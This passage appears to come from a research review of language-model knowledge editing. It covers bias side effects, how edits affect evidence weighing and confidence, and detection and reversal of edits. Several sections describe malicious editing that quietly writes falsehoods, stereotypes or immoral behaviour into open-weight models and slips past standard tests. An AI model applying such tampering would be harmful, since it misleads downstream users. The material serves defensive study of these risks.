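The ratings don't compare text about the edited subjects with text about real women. Most of the gender edits went from male to female, and the annotators' definition of sexism covers negative or stereotyped statements about women, which a text about a man will rarely contain. GPT-J may write just as many of these statements about women whose gender nobody has edited, in which case the edit only exposed Schawlow to a bias the model already had. The same applies to citizenship, where most of the edits that raters saw changed a European's citizenship to a country in Asia, the Middle East or Africa.

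One could check this by having the unedited model describe real women in physics and comparing those texts with the edited model's texts about Schawlow. Any extra sexism in the edited model's texts would be an effect of editing. I suspect there would be some, because "a female cat" is an odd thing to write about any physicist. But the phrase seems to reflect a damaged representation of one man more than a belief about women.

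An edit that made the model prejudiced should also change its texts about other people, but raters saw only texts about the edited person. *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?* (2024) did find that bias spread to unrelated questions, but only after deliberately injecting a stereotyped sentence rather than an ordinary fact.

Another possible explanation for the loss of confidence about other people is that a model stores facts about less-documented people more weakly, so any disturbance affects those facts more. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a review of research on Wikipedia, reports that women and people of color are less likely to have an article than equally notable white men. *Understanding Structured Knowledge Production* (Ma and Zhang, 2023) describes disparities in how Wikidata covers people from two countries.

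The citizenship result with MEND fits this explanation, but the birthplace result doesn't, and the model lost no more confidence about women than about men. The birthplace result may be partly an artifact of subtracting probabilities. Models start out more confident about well-documented people, so that confidence can fall further. If the right birthplace leads the wrong one by 0.05 for one person and 0.60 for another, only the second lead can shrink by 0.15 without the wrong answer becoming more likely.

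To separate these explanations, researchers would need to know the model's confidence about each group before the edit and how often each person appears in training text, and they would need to compare the edit with random noise of the same size. If the noise reduced confidence about East Asian citizens as much as MEND did, the unequal loss would come from what the model had learned before editing. The harm to someone whose citizenship the model now gets wrong is the same under either explanation.

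### Few later tests

No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated Seesaw-CF on newer models or editors, so it is still unclear whether AlphaEdit, or any other editor built for thousands of edits, affects some groups more than others. Suresh and Hariharan's study of AlphaEdit included tests of reading comprehension, common sense and refusals, but none that compared demographic groups.

Other recent work, such as *BiasEdit* (2025), uses editing to remove bias. Standard editors are poorly suited to this. *LFTF* (2025) applied MEND, MEMIT, ROME and a corrected version of ROME to Llama-3.2-3B to balance its gendered predictions. Before editing, the model continued "The nurse smiled because" with "she" 53% of the time and "he" 2% of the time. After editing, it used "she" 0% of the time and "he" 100% of the time. These editors are designed to make one answer the most likely, so they replaced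 the stereotype with its reverse.

Researchers have studied how editing affects a model's confidence more than how it affects bias. In *Knowledge Editing Induces Underconfidence in Language Models*, Hasegawa, Sakai and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. They measured confidence only on the edited facts and did not compare groups of people.

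## Do edits change how a model weighs evidence and how sure it is?

A thousand edits can make a chat model worse at choosing between its memory and a document in its prompt, even on unedited facts and with little or no loss on MMLU. Random changes to the weights cause much less of this harm, so general damage is a poor explanation. This evidence comes from one paper with fewer than 200 usable test facts per model. Another study found that models tend to be underconfident about edited facts, but this also happens when the new fact is only in the prompt.

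### Measuring the choice between memory and a document

Many systems search a collection of documents and put the results into the model's prompt. If a document contradicts what the model learned in training, the model has to favor one or the other. Anand tested whether editing a model changes which one it favors for facts that were not edited.

For each test question *q*, there are two candidate answers. One is the answer the unedited model gives from memory, and the other is a competing answer. The model reads a passage *c* along with the question, and the measure is

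M = log P(competing answer | *q*, *c*) − log P(remembered answer | *q*, *c*).

Suppose a model has learned that a museum is in Paris, and its prompt includes a passage that places the museum in Lyon. Before editing, the model gives Paris a probability of 0.80 and Lyon 0.08, so M, the log-odds of Lyon over Paris, is −2.3, and the learned answer is more likely. After editing, the model gives Paris 0.20 and Lyon 0.40 with the same passage, so M is 0.7, and the passage's answer is more likely. The edits have moved the log-odds by 3.0 toward the passage's answer.

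Each question comes with four passages. One agrees with the model's memory, and the other three give the same competing answer. Of those three, one presents the answer as a genuine update, one as a plain but false claim, and one as a claim that appeals to authority without support. A careful reader should accept the update and reject the other two. In this test, only the wording separates good evidence from bad, whereas real documents also differ in date, source and detail.

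The average change in log-odds can be misleading. In Anand's pilot with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small matrices added to the original weights, the log-odds for false claims moved away from the passage by 2.70 on average after 1,000 edits, but by 6.06 at the median. Large shifts toward the passage on some facts had reduced the average. The standard deviation across facts fell from 12.08 to 5.56. The unedited model had relied heavily on memory for some facts and readily followed the passage for others, and the edited model's behavior varied less from fact to fact.

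### The area under the risk-coverage curve

A smaller spread does no harm by itself if the model is still right when it is most confident. To check this, Anand ranked the model's decisions by how strongly it preferred one answer, whichever it was. A cautious system could act only on the highest-ranked decisions and leave the rest to a person. Coverage is the share of decisions the system acts on, and risk is the error rate among them. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) explains that the area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of the error rates at evenly spaced levels of coverage. A lower value is better.

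Suppose a model makes four decisions and gets one wrong, so its accuracy is 75%. If the wrong decision is the one it is least confident in, the error rates are 0%, 0%, 0% and 25% as coverage grows from one decision to four, and the area under the curve is 0.06. If the wrong decision is the one it is most confident in, the error rates are 100%, 50%, 33% and 25%, and the area is 0.52.

Halving every log-odds value would leave the area unchanged because it wouldn't change the ranking. Extra errors also raise the area, so Anand's claim that it changes only when editing changes the ranking is too strong. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) tries to remove the effect of accuracy by subtracting the area for the best possible ranking. The adjusted figure still depends on accuracy, according to *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification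 Systems* (2024).

### Results after 1,000 edits

Anand made 1,000 sequential CounterFact edits to Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 500 test questions shared no subjects with the edits, but Anand could use only the 174 that the unedited model answered confidently and correctly under three different prompt wordings. The table compares the editing methods with random noise. Spread is the standard deviation of the log-odds on false claims, relative to the unedited model.

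| | MMLU, percent | Perplexity | Spread | Rise in area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.75 | 9.8 | 1.00 | 0 |
| Noise matched in size | 62.50 | 9.9 | 0.98 | 0.005 |
| Gentle LoRA | 62.75 | 29.0 | 0.64 | 0.107 |
| MEMIT | 60.50 | 11.5 | 0.62 | 0.102 |
| Aggressive LoRA | 61.00 | 39.2 | 0.46 | 0.124 |
| Strongest noise | 37.25 | 26.0 | – | 0.088 |
| AlphaEdit | 27.50 | 30.7 | 0.53 | 0.164 |

AlphaEdit's row is not informative about evidence, because the model had fallen to about the level of guessing on MMLU.

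Among the most confident quarter of decisions, the error rate rose by 12.5 points, from 21.7% to 34.2%. The overall error rate rose by about a third as much, or around four points. An extra four points of error at every level of coverage would raise the area under the risk-coverage curve by only 0.04, so most of the 0.107 increase seems to come from errors shifting toward decisions made with higher confidence.

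The unchanged MMLU score after gentle LoRA is weak evidence that the edits did no harm, because the test could easily miss a loss of a point or two. All the scores are multiples of a quarter point, which suggests a test of 400 questions, and three runs with matched noise ranged from 61.25% to 63.25%. Perplexity also nearly tripled, so the gentle edits did damage the model in some way.

### What the noise controls rule out

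As a control, Anand used random noise that matched the size of the edit in each layer and, like an edit, acted in only a few directions. This noise raised the area by only 0.005. The refusal experiments did not include such a control.

An edit may still do more general damage than noise of the same size. The Qwen results also include only one matched-noise condition, although the editing methods probably made changes of different sizes. The five stronger noise levels are therefore more convincing. The strongest lowered MMLU by 25 points and raised the area by 0.088. MEMIT raised the area by 0.102 but lowered MMLU by only about two points and hardly changed perplexity, so general damage as measured by these two scores can't explain the increase.

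The case is weaker for gentle LoRA, although Anand presents it as the cleanest result. At a similar perplexity, noise did more than 80% as much harm as gentle LoRA.

MMLU may also make MEMIT look less damaging than it is. MEMIT's formula protects keys drawn from Wikipedia text, and many MMLU questions are encyclopedic. In *Moir*, Qwen3-8B's MMLU score stayed near its original level under this kind of protection while its arithmetic and coding scores collapsed. After 5,000 sequential AlphaEdit edits, the model solved 0.2% of arithmetic word problems, down from 88.2%. When the researchers replaced the Wikipedia text with text generated by the model, the edited model still solved 56.6%. Random noise doesn't protect these keys, so a noised model and a MEMIT model with the same MMLU score may not be equally damaged. This objection doesn't apply to LoRA, which uses no Wikipedia sample.

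#### More credulous or more stubborn?

At the median, MEMIT moved the model's log-odds 1.69 toward the passage, while gentle LoRA moved them 8.47 away from it. Noise also moved them toward the passage, by 1.25, while lowering MMLU slightly more than MEMIT did, so most of MEMIT's shift could be due to general damage. MEMIT reduced the spread much more than this noise did on all three kinds of conflicting passage, but there was no clear difference when the passage agreed with memory.

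Anand also fitted a statistical model to the changes in log-odds across editors and types of passage. Its coefficients come closest to directly testing whether a language model can tell good evidence from bad. The table shows how much further each change moved the language model toward the passage's answer than it did for a genuine update.

| | Plain false claim | Unsupported authority |
|---|---|---|
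| Matched noise | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| MEMIT | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Gentle LoRA | 3.1 | 5.2 |

MEMIT made the model more likely to follow each of the three kinds of passage, but the increase was smallest for genuine updates. Gentle LoRA made it less likely to follow each kind, and the decrease was largest for genuine updates. With both methods, the model's tendency to follow bad evidence rose relative to its tendency to follow genuine updates.

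#### No single layer is responsible

MEMIT changes five layers in Qwen. Anand saved the five weight changes and applied them to the original model in different combinations. Applying any one alone left the spread between 0.97 and 1.03, which is close to no effect. Applying any four gave 0.79 to 0.85, and applying all five gave 0.62. The harm depends on the changes acting together, so testing the edited layers one at a time would have missed almost all of it.

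### Answers from retrieved documents

In a more realistic test, the model wrote its own answers with search results in the prompt. For every test fact, the collection held a correct document, an outdated one and an adversarial one, along with 600 unrelated documents. Anand ran the search once and gave the same three results to every version of the model, so differences in accuracy can't come from the search.

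The unedited model answered 59.2% of the questions correctly. After 1,000 edits, accuracy fell to 45.4% with MEMIT and 47.1% with gentle LoRA. These percentages are consistent with testing the same 174 facts each time, with 103 correct answers before editing and 79 after MEMIT.

For every question, the search gave the model all three competing documents, two misleading and one correct. An ordinary search would produce fewer conflicts, so the loss in normal use would probably be smaller. Anand also doesn't report retrieval accuracy for the noised models, so general damage may explain part of the 14-point drop.

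Across five versions of the model, those with a larger rise in the area tended to have lower retrieval accuracy. Predicting which individual facts would fail was harder. For gentle LoRA, the edited model's log-odds predicted failures with a score of 0.70, where 0.5 is guessing. For MEMIT, the score was 0.51, worse than the 0.60 from the model's confidence before editing. A developer could use the measure to compare two edited models, but not to decide which of a MEMIT model's answers to distrust.

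### How general is the effect?

Gentle LoRA raised the area in every variation Anand tried. The rise was 0.118 when the test questions shared neither subjects nor relations with the edits, and 0.135 with reworded questions. On ZsRE, where only 66 facts were usable, it was 0.074. The matched noise stayed below 0.006 in all these tests.

The size of the effect is uncertain. On Mistral-7B-Instruct, with 167 usable facts, Anand applied the same 1,000 edits in three orders and got rises of 0.090, 0.149 and 0.047. The results for MEMIT on Qwen varied less, with rises of 0.102 and 0.107 for two orders, but gentle LoRA seems to have been run only once on Qwen.

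It is also unclear whether true updates would have the same effect. CounterFact's edits are false by design, and training on a thousand false statements might by itself change how a model treats evidence. To test this, Anand gave each subject the new answer from another fact. With aggressive LoRA, 100 shuffled edits compressed the spread about as much as 100 normal ones (0.45 and 0.49), so the particular pairings didn't matter, and Anand treats that editor's result as an artifact of fine-tuning. But the shuffled answers were also false, so the test doesn't show whether true updates would act differently. At 1,000 edits, shuffling damaged the model so badly (MMLU was 39% for aggressive LoRA and 28% for MEMIT) that the comparison no longer worked.

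### Collapse under published settings

After 1,000 edits, three of the five model-editor combinations fell to about chance on MMLU: AlphaEdit on Qwen (27.5%), MEMIT on Mistral (24.3%) and aggressive LoRA on Mistral (21.3%). Edit success stayed at 100% throughout, and locality looked normal.

Anand used the settings for MEMIT and AlphaEdit from the EasyEdit software package, except that, to save computation, Anand took the statistics on ordinary text from 20,000 samples instead of 100,000. The smaller sample could leave more of the model's knowledge unprotected. *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* (2026) also used 20,000 Wikipedia articles and EasyEdit's settings for AlphaEdit on Qwen2.5-7B, and 99% of unrelated answers survived. But that experiment restored the weights after every edit, so it can't show whether a small sample matters when edits accumulate.

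AlphaEdit's collapse on Qwen also depended on the order of the edits and how many were applied at once. The table shows results after 1,000 edits in each case.

| AlphaEdit on Qwen | MMLU, percent | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Default batch size, first order | 27.5 | 30.7 |
| Default batch size, second order | 24.5 | 1,766 |
| Default batch size, third order | 51.8 | 15.3 |
| Batches of 200 | 57.5 | 11.9 |
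| Batches of 50 | 22.8 | 63.1 |

With one ordering of the edits, the model was damaged but still worked. Larger batches also helped, as they had with MEMIT in earlier experiments. After 100 edits, every version was still within about a point of the unedited model. The result shows that AlphaEdit can fail at this scale, but it is not an estimate of how many edits Qwen can withstand.

AlphaEdit seemed to do better when Suresh and Hariharan made 2,000 edits to Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller relative of Anand's model. Edit success was 99.8%, and locality fell only from 84.0% to 80.0%. But they didn't test that model on MMLU, and in Anand's experiments, models that had already collapsed still got good scores of this kind.

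### Confidence in the edited facts

Hasegawa and colleagues studied whether a model's confidence in an edited fact matches how often it gives the right answer. They applied ROME, MEND and IKE to five base models and their chat versions. One edit changes Leonardo DiCaprio's citizenship to Syria. The edited model then completes the original prompt and a paraphrase of it.

Their measure of over- or underconfidence groups answers by confidence, subtracts accuracy from confidence in each group, and takes a weighted average. The resulting gap equals average confidence minus overall accuracy, so a negative gap means the model is right more often than its probabilities suggest. The table gives results, in percent, for paraphrases on a Wikidata-based set of false facts. Average confidence is calculated from the published accuracy and gap.

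| | Accuracy | Average confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct, unedited | 20.5 | 24.3 | +3.8 |
| ROME | 64.2 | 55.6 | −8.6 |
| MEND | 32.9 | 52.3 | +19.4 |
| IKE | 69.4 | 53.6 | −15.8 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat, unedited | 21.6 | 32.0 | +10.4 |
| ROME | 40.3 | 43.3 | +3.0 |
| MEND | 13.7 | 34.6 | +20.9 |
| IKE | 78.6 | 79.6 | +1.0 |

On these paraphrases, ROME moved all ten models toward underconfidence, and IKE moved nine. MEND moved eight toward overconfidence, but it often failed to insert the new fact. A model can move toward underconfidence even as its confidence rises, if its accuracy rises more. After ROME edits, Llama-3's average confidence more than doubled, but its accuracy tripled. Llama-2 started out overconfident, so a shift toward underconfidence improved its calibration.

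Damage to the weights can't be the general explanation, because IKE changes only the prompt. Hasegawa and colleagues suggest that editing methods stop once the new answer is the most probable. If a model gives "Syria" a probability of 0.55 every time, the edit succeeds 100% of the time, but the model looks underconfident by 45 percentage points.

The comparison with the unedited model has two weaknesses. The score before the edit is based on the true answer, while the score afterward is based on the false one. The unedited Qwen models also scored zero on both datasets, which suggests a scoring problem, since a 7-billion-parameter model should get at least a few of the facts right. ROME's shift still appears in all eight other models.

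These results and Anand's are compatible because they concern different facts and different kinds of confidence. Hasegawa and colleagues examined single edits and asked whether the model's probabilities were too high or too low for the edited facts. Anand examined untouched facts after 1,000 edits and asked whether errors had moved into the decisions the model was surest about. The difference matters in practice. If a help desk sends low-confidence answers to a person for review, an underconfident model would waste staff time, while a model with errors among its most confident answers would send those errors to customers unreviewed.

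A standard calibration test would probably miss that second problem. Anand also measured expected calibration error, the average size of the gap between confidence and accuracy. It was 0.296 before editing, 0.299 after gentle LoRA, 0.311 after MEMIT, and 0.313 with matched noise, which barely affected how the model weighed evidence.

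## What happens when the edit itself is false, prejudiced or moral?

One edit can make a safety-trained chat model repeat a falsehood or stereotype when asked about it directly, and standard ability tests don't reveal the change. False facts that ROME or MEMIT writes into the weights seldom carry over into multi-step answers. Two studies report that a single prejudiced or immoral edit also changes a model's answers to unrelated questions. Neither compared such edits with neutral ones, so part of the change may come from how the tests count answers.

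### Writing in a falsehood

In *Can Editing LLMs Inject Harm?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues edited five chat models with ROME, by fine-tuning a single layer, and by putting the new statement in the prompt. They used 100 falsehoods that contradict common sense, such as "Vaccines contain microchips", and 100 specialist ones, such as "Osteoblasts impede myelination". The table shows the percentage of questions to which the models gave the false answer after a ROME edit. The last question for each falsehood uses another name for the subject, such as "immunizations" for "vaccines".

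| | Common sense: edited question | Paraphrase | Other name | Specialist: edited question | Paraphrase | Other name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 90 | 70 | 72 | 52 | 47 | 29 |
| Mistral-7B v0.1 | 85 | 40 | 55 | 83 | 43 | 17 |
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 73 | 54 | 53 | 58 | 49 | 13 |
| Alpaca-7B | 45 | 32 | 23 | 53 | 38 | 6 |
| Vicuna-7B | 75 | 47 | 49 | 80 | 61 | 13 |

Before editing, the models gave the false answer to at most 5% of the questions the edits targeted. Safety training evidently doesn't stop ROME from inserting a dangerous claim about vaccines into a model, which makes sense because ROME changes a weight matrix directly and the model has no chance to refuse.

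Chen and colleagues conclude that commonsense falsehoods are easier to insert than specialist ones. On the edited question, this is clearly true for Llama-3 and the newer Mistral, but specialist falsehoods were slightly easier to insert in Alpaca and Vicuna. The gap is consistent only when the question uses another name for the subject, and some of those names are poor substitutes. For example, one question calls tachyons "hypothetical particles", which also describes many other things.

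The models also had to answer with a word or a short phrase, so they could not add a doubt or a correction. Edited facts often fade in longer conversations, so these percentages probably overstate how often a user would see the falsehood in ordinary use.

### False facts in multi-step answers

A false fact does more harm if the model also reasons from it. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested this with false facts from an existing dataset of multi-step questions. The table gives the results for Llama-3-8B-Instruct, in percent, before and after editing.

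| | Edited facts recalled | Final answers that follow from the edits |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 23.7 → 100 | 15.6 → 21.0 |
| MEMIT | 24.0 → 92.0 | 15.0 → 16.1 |
| IKE (new fact in the prompt) | 27.4 → 55.9 | 13.8 → 30.1 |
| WISE (side memory) | 27.6 → 100 | 13.3 → 47.9 |

With ROME, the model recalled every false fact, but its score on the final answers that depend on them rose by only about five points. MEMIT's gain of one point is too small to mean much, since the unedited model's score varies by more than two points between rows of the table. Mistral and Qwen2.5 gave similar results for both methods. Mao and colleagues write that malicious editing can reliably induce incorrect reasoning, but for weight edits with ROME and MEMIT, their figures show only that the model repeats the falsehood when asked for it and mostly fails to reason from it.

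Portability tests found the same weakness in ordinary edits, and here it limits the harm. Methods that pass on consequences well can do more harm, because a model that reasons well from a true update will also reason well from a false one. When Mao and colleagues supplied the false facts to GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 through prompting methods designed for multi-step questions, the best method led to the false conclusion about 70% of the time. However, an attacker who uses these prompting methods has to control what goes into the prompt, which is a different problem from tampering with the weights.

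Final answers followed from real-world updates more often than from invented facts. With ROME on Llama-3, the rates were 45.6% and 21.0%. Mao and colleagues suggest that models adopt plausible changes more readily. Shorter chains of reasoning may explain much of the difference, because 76% of the questions about real updates need only two steps, compared with 38% of those about invented facts.

### Does one prejudiced sentence make a model more biased?

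Chen and colleagues also wrote stereotypes into models, for example that the poor performer in a math class is female. They then described a class with a girl and a boy and asked for the poor performer's gender, which the description doesn't reveal. The right answer is therefore that it can't be determined. Unedited Llama-3 gave the stereotyped answer to 44% of the gender questions and 15% of the race questions. After ROME edits, those rates rose to 92% and 100%.

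More alarmingly, they found that a biased edit can also increase bias on questions unrelated to it. They inserted stereotyped sentences one at a time, five for each of five categories (gender, race, religion, sexual orientation and disability), and tested the model on all five categories. After they used ROME to write a gender stereotype into Llama-3, the bias score rose for gender and for most of the other categories, including race and religion. The preprint calls this a "catastrophic impact" on fairness. The abstract of the version published in 2026 is worded more cautiously, stating that one such sentence "can degrade the overall fairness".

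#### What the bias score counts

The questions come from BBQ, a benchmark of ambiguous situations. In one, a woman and a man arrive late for a board meeting, and the model is asked for the secretary's gender. The bias score is the share of answers that don't amount to "unknown", so an answer that goes against the stereotype also counts as biased, as would an irrelevant one.

This matters because every prejudiced edit replaces the answer "unknown" with a group's name. Suppose an unedited model answers "unknown" to 20 of 25 questions, for a score of 20%. If it answers "unknown" to only 15 after the edit and guesses at the rest, its score rises to 40%, even if the new guesses are split evenly between the stereotyped group and the other one. The edit may have taught the model to name someone when it should abstain, which would raise the score in all five categories.

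ROME could spread such a habit through overlapping keys. The subjects of these edits are descriptions made of common words, such as "poor performer in math", and the test questions use similar descriptions in nearly the same format. The keys for these descriptions probably overlap more than the keys for two people's names would.

#### Variation between sentences

The effect also depends heavily on which sentence the edit inserts. The table gives the standard deviation of Llama-3's bias score across the five gender sentences, in percentage points.

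| | Gender | Race | Religion | Sexual orientation | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 9.7 | 11.6 | 5.7 | 5.1 | 10.3 |
| Fine-tuning | 15.5 | 21.8 | 12.8 | 11.0 | 4.1 |
| Statement in the prompt | 1.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |

Each category has 25 to 27 questions, so one answer changes the score by about four points. With a standard deviation of 11.6, the average over five sentences is uncertain by about five points either way, so a rise of a few points would be hard to distinguish from noise, unlike a large one. On the older Mistral, the scores varied less, by at most 9.5 points.

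As the last row shows, putting a stereotype in the prompt raised general bias much less than writing the same content into the weights with ROME or fine-tuning. The change to the weights must therefore contribute to the wider effect, either by making the model abstain less often or by disturbing it more generally.

A neutral edit could separate these explanations, but Chen and colleagues did not include one in the bias test. For instance, they could have taught the model that the person with the umbrella is the woman, which also replaces "unknown" with a group but contains no stereotype. If this edit raised the scores as much as the math sentence did, the cause would be the model no longer answering "unknown". They could also have tested an edit that reverses a stereotype, or counted how often the new guesses match the stereotype.

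If an edit only made a model stop abstaining, that would still be a side effect. A model that guesses a stranger's race without evidence is less honest than one that abstains, and its guesses could lead to unfair treatment. But this fault is different from a new prejudice against women that spreads to other groups, and a developer would fix the two differently.

### Edits that target moral behavior

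Huang, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Model Editing as a Double-Edged Sword*, used editing to change what a model says it would do in a moral situation, or whether it judges an action to be wrong. In one scenario, a student discusses a group project with classmates. The good action is to credit the others, and the bad one is to exaggerate one's own part. An edit treats the situation as the subject and the action as the object, just as a factual edit would treat a tower as the subject and its city as the object.

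The benchmark combines ten datasets with 1,001 scenarios. ROME and a form of fine-tuning changed the targeted answer in most cases, toward either good or bad behavior, across open models such as Llama-3 and Qwen3. Closed models could only be steered through the prompt, and instructions to behave well worked better on them than instructions to behave badly. Newer models and those trained to reason at length generally resisted the bad instructions better. Claude 3.7 and OpenAI's o3, for example, were more robust than Claude 3.5 and GPT-4o. All of these closed models are now more than a year old.

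Huang and colleagues then made a single edit and measured accuracy on other moral questions. They report broad shifts, and ROME and fine-tuning again had more effect than the prompt. Questions about justice and virtue were the most sensitive to editing, and questions about duties were the least.

A drop in this accuracy is hard to interpret by itself because the datasets contain about as many acceptable actions as wrong ones. If an edit teaches the model to answer "not wrong" and the model starts to repeat that label, its accuracy moves toward 50% without any change in its moral judgments. Better evidence of changed moral judgments would be accuracy well below 50%, or a rise above the original score after a benevolent edit, since repeating one label can't produce that rise on a balanced test. As with the bias score, an edit that changes a label on a non-moral question would have been a useful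 control.

Another problem is that people disagree about the right answer in the hardest scenarios. In one, a family asks a doctor to end the suffering of a terminally ill patient who can no longer speak, and the benchmark labels refusal as the good action. A shift in a model's answers to such questions measures agreement with the labels more than ethics.

In the refusal experiments, making just 5% of the edits harmful at least doubled Llama-3's rate of unsafe answers, which is stronger evidence that harmful content spreads. A moral edit could plausibly spread in a similar way, but the single-edit studies don't show how far.

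### Why ability tests miss these edits

After a single ROME edit that inserted a falsehood, Llama-3's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no knowledge questions, fell from 62.4% to 61.1%. It was 62.0% after a prejudiced edit and 59.9% after an edit that corrected an error. Scores on three other tests changed just as little. Chen and colleagues conclude that harmful edits are stealthy and that users can't tell them from helpful ones.

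This result is to be expected, because a single edit rarely damages a model's general abilities and a general knowledge test doesn't include questions about what vaccines contain. The result shows that these tests are the wrong tool for finding a bad edit, but it doesn't show whether a better tool would work.

One of the tests also looks unreliable. The unedited Llama-3 scores 99.6% on arithmetic word problems, although it is instructed to give only a number. That is implausibly high for an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 (even the newer Qwen3-8B scored lower in other experiments), and small losses are hard to detect when a score is this close to the maximum.

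*EditRisk-Bench* reports the same pattern, but its figures for ROME edits add no independent evidence. Those for prejudiced edits match Chen and colleagues' to the last digit, and those for unsafe edits match Huang and colleagues'. Mixing figures from different sources also makes a prejudiced edit seem to improve factual recall from 33.0% to 35.9%, although the unedited model in the original study already scored 35.8%.

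When Mao and colleagues wrote single false facts into Llama-3, locality was only 41.7% with ROME and 36.8% with MEMIT. By that measure, both methods disturbed many unrelated facts, so the edits would go unnoticed only by someone who relied on broad ability tests.

### The threat to shared models

Many developers publish their models' weights, and anyone can download, modify and republish them. Youssef and colleagues argue that editing makes this practice riskier. Free software is available for most editing methods, an edit usually needs only one example, and MEMIT can change ten facts in a 7-billion-parameter model in under three minutes. Hosting platforms don't check whether a republished model was trained the way its publisher says. A model advertised as better at summarizing news could be better at it but also contain a few political falsehoods inserted by editing. A user who noticed one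 would probably assume it was an ordinary AI mistake.

They answer three objections. One is that editing ruins models, which would make it useless to an attacker. They reply that researchers have fixed the known collapses. That is too optimistic for long sequences of edits, but an attacker who wants to change one fact doesn't need a long sequence, so the objection fails for the attack that matters most. Another objection is that most people use closed models such as ChatGPT. They reply that journalists and organizations with strict privacy needs often run open models, and that their readers and customers receive the output indirectly.

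The third objection is that unedited models already contain bias and errors, so editing adds nothing new. Youssef and colleagues reply that many detection methods look for systematic patterns, which a model with one targeted falsehood may not show. This is a good reply to the claim that existing checks are enough, but it does less to show that editing is the main danger, because someone who can publish altered weights could also fine-tune the model on false statements. Editing takes fewer resources and is more precise. The malicious uses that Youssef and colleagues list come from research experiments, not known attacks.

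The proposed remedies include platforms that verify claimed updates, models that break if someone without a private key edits them, and voluntary badges for publishers who declare their edits. Verification would address the problem most directly. A badge would help honest publishers earn trust, but a dishonest publisher could declare edits other than the ones it made.

### Detecting and reversing edits

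*Has this Fact been Edited?* (2024) presents a classifier that decides whether a model's answer comes from its original training or from a later edit. The classifier uses the last layer's hidden state and the 1,000 highest next-token probabilities. The researchers trained it on 126 facts, half of them edited. The table gives its F1 scores on GPT-J. F1 combines the share of edits found with the share of detections that are correct. A classifier trained on the unedited model, which has no edits to detect, scored 46 to 48. MALMEN is a learned editor, like MEND.

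| | ZsRE | CounterFact |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 98.0 | 90.7 |
| MEMIT | 88.7 | 77.9 |
| MEND | 81.4 | 59.4 |
| MALMEN | 76.0 | 62.0 |

ROME edits are the easiest to detect because they make the model unusually confident in the edited answer. The classifier also worked on instruction-tuned versions of the same models, so a user could train it on a public base model and apply it to someone else's variant. But the classifier has to match the editing method, and Mao and colleagues also found that detection did not transfer well to unfamiliar methods.

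The rarity of edited facts is a bigger obstacle to detection than the table suggests. Half the facts in the test were edited, whereas a tampered model might have ten false facts among all those it stores. In its best case, the classifier wrongly flags about 1.4% of unedited facts. If someone checked 10,000 facts that included all ten edits, it would flag about 148, of which only about ten would be edited. The user would also have to think to check the facts that had been edited.

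Examining the weights avoids that problem. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that infers the new object of an edit, such as "Rome", from the edited weights alone. The method can also distinguish edited weights from unedited ones and restore the model's original answers without access to the original model. To reverse an edit, it replaces the edited matrix with an approximation that leaves out the strongest components. This fits how ROME works, because a large rank-one update adds one strong component to the matrix. Both this method and the mask that recovered most old facts after ROME and MEMIT edits count against Mao and colleagues' view that weight edits are difficult to undo without the original weights.

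When a model has both good and bad edits, removing a whole component may undo both. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) points out that one component may hold information about several facts. Its method aims to undo selected edits and keep the rest by shrinking individual entries within the strongest components. It relies on the hypothesis that each fact uses only a few of those entries.

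### Do edits survive fine-tuning?

Companies often fine-tune open models, which might remove a hidden edit or a useful one. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editor, number of edits and type of fine-tuning. The table shows edit success, in percent, after 1,000 ZsRE edits, before and after fine-tuning on commonsense reasoning questions. DoRA is a variant of LoRA.

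| | Before fine-tuning | LoRA | DoRA | All weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J, AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL, MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL, AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama-2, AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

Fine-tuning usually erases some edits, and how many depends most on the model. Fine-tuning all of GPT-J's weights left almost every edit in place, but doing the same to Llama-2 removed most of its edits. (The figures for MEMIT on Llama-2 are identical for ZsRE and CounterFact at 1,000 edits, so at least one set is wrong.) Fine-tuning is therefore not a reliable way for a company to remove edits from a model it doesn't trust, and it may also erase a developer's corrections.

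Cheng and colleagues report that fine-tuning undid up to 25.27% of successful edits, with the highest share for AlphaEdit on GPT-J with 10,000 edits. But edit success in that condition fell from 89.8% to 50.0%, which would require at least 44% of the successful edits to fail. The two measures must score edits differently, and the 25.27% figure probably understates the loss.

They suggest that AlphaEdit's edits are fragile because they lie in directions that ordinary text hardly uses, where fine-tuning can overwrite them freely. The algebra only partly supports this explanation. A plain training step changes a matrix's response only to keys that occur in the training text, so it should not affect unused directions. However, changes in other layers could still alter the subject's key or how the model reads out the new value.

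Fine-tuning can erase an edit without restoring the correct answer. In one example, an edit changed the workplace of the engraver Laurent Cars from Paris to Philadelphia, and after fine-tuning the model answered London. Among the edits that Cheng and colleagues inspected, the surviving ones tended to have more common words as answers, such as "English" or "piano", than the erased ones.

Wen and Zhang (2025) found in *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models* that models forget edited facts much more readily during fine-tuning than facts learned in pretraining. Freezing the edited layers significantly improved retention. Cheng and colleagues seem to have found the opposite effect from freezing on Llama-2. After 100 AlphaEdit edits, edit success was 98% when they fine-tuned all layers, 72% when they froze the edited layers, and 66% when they trained only the edited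 layers.

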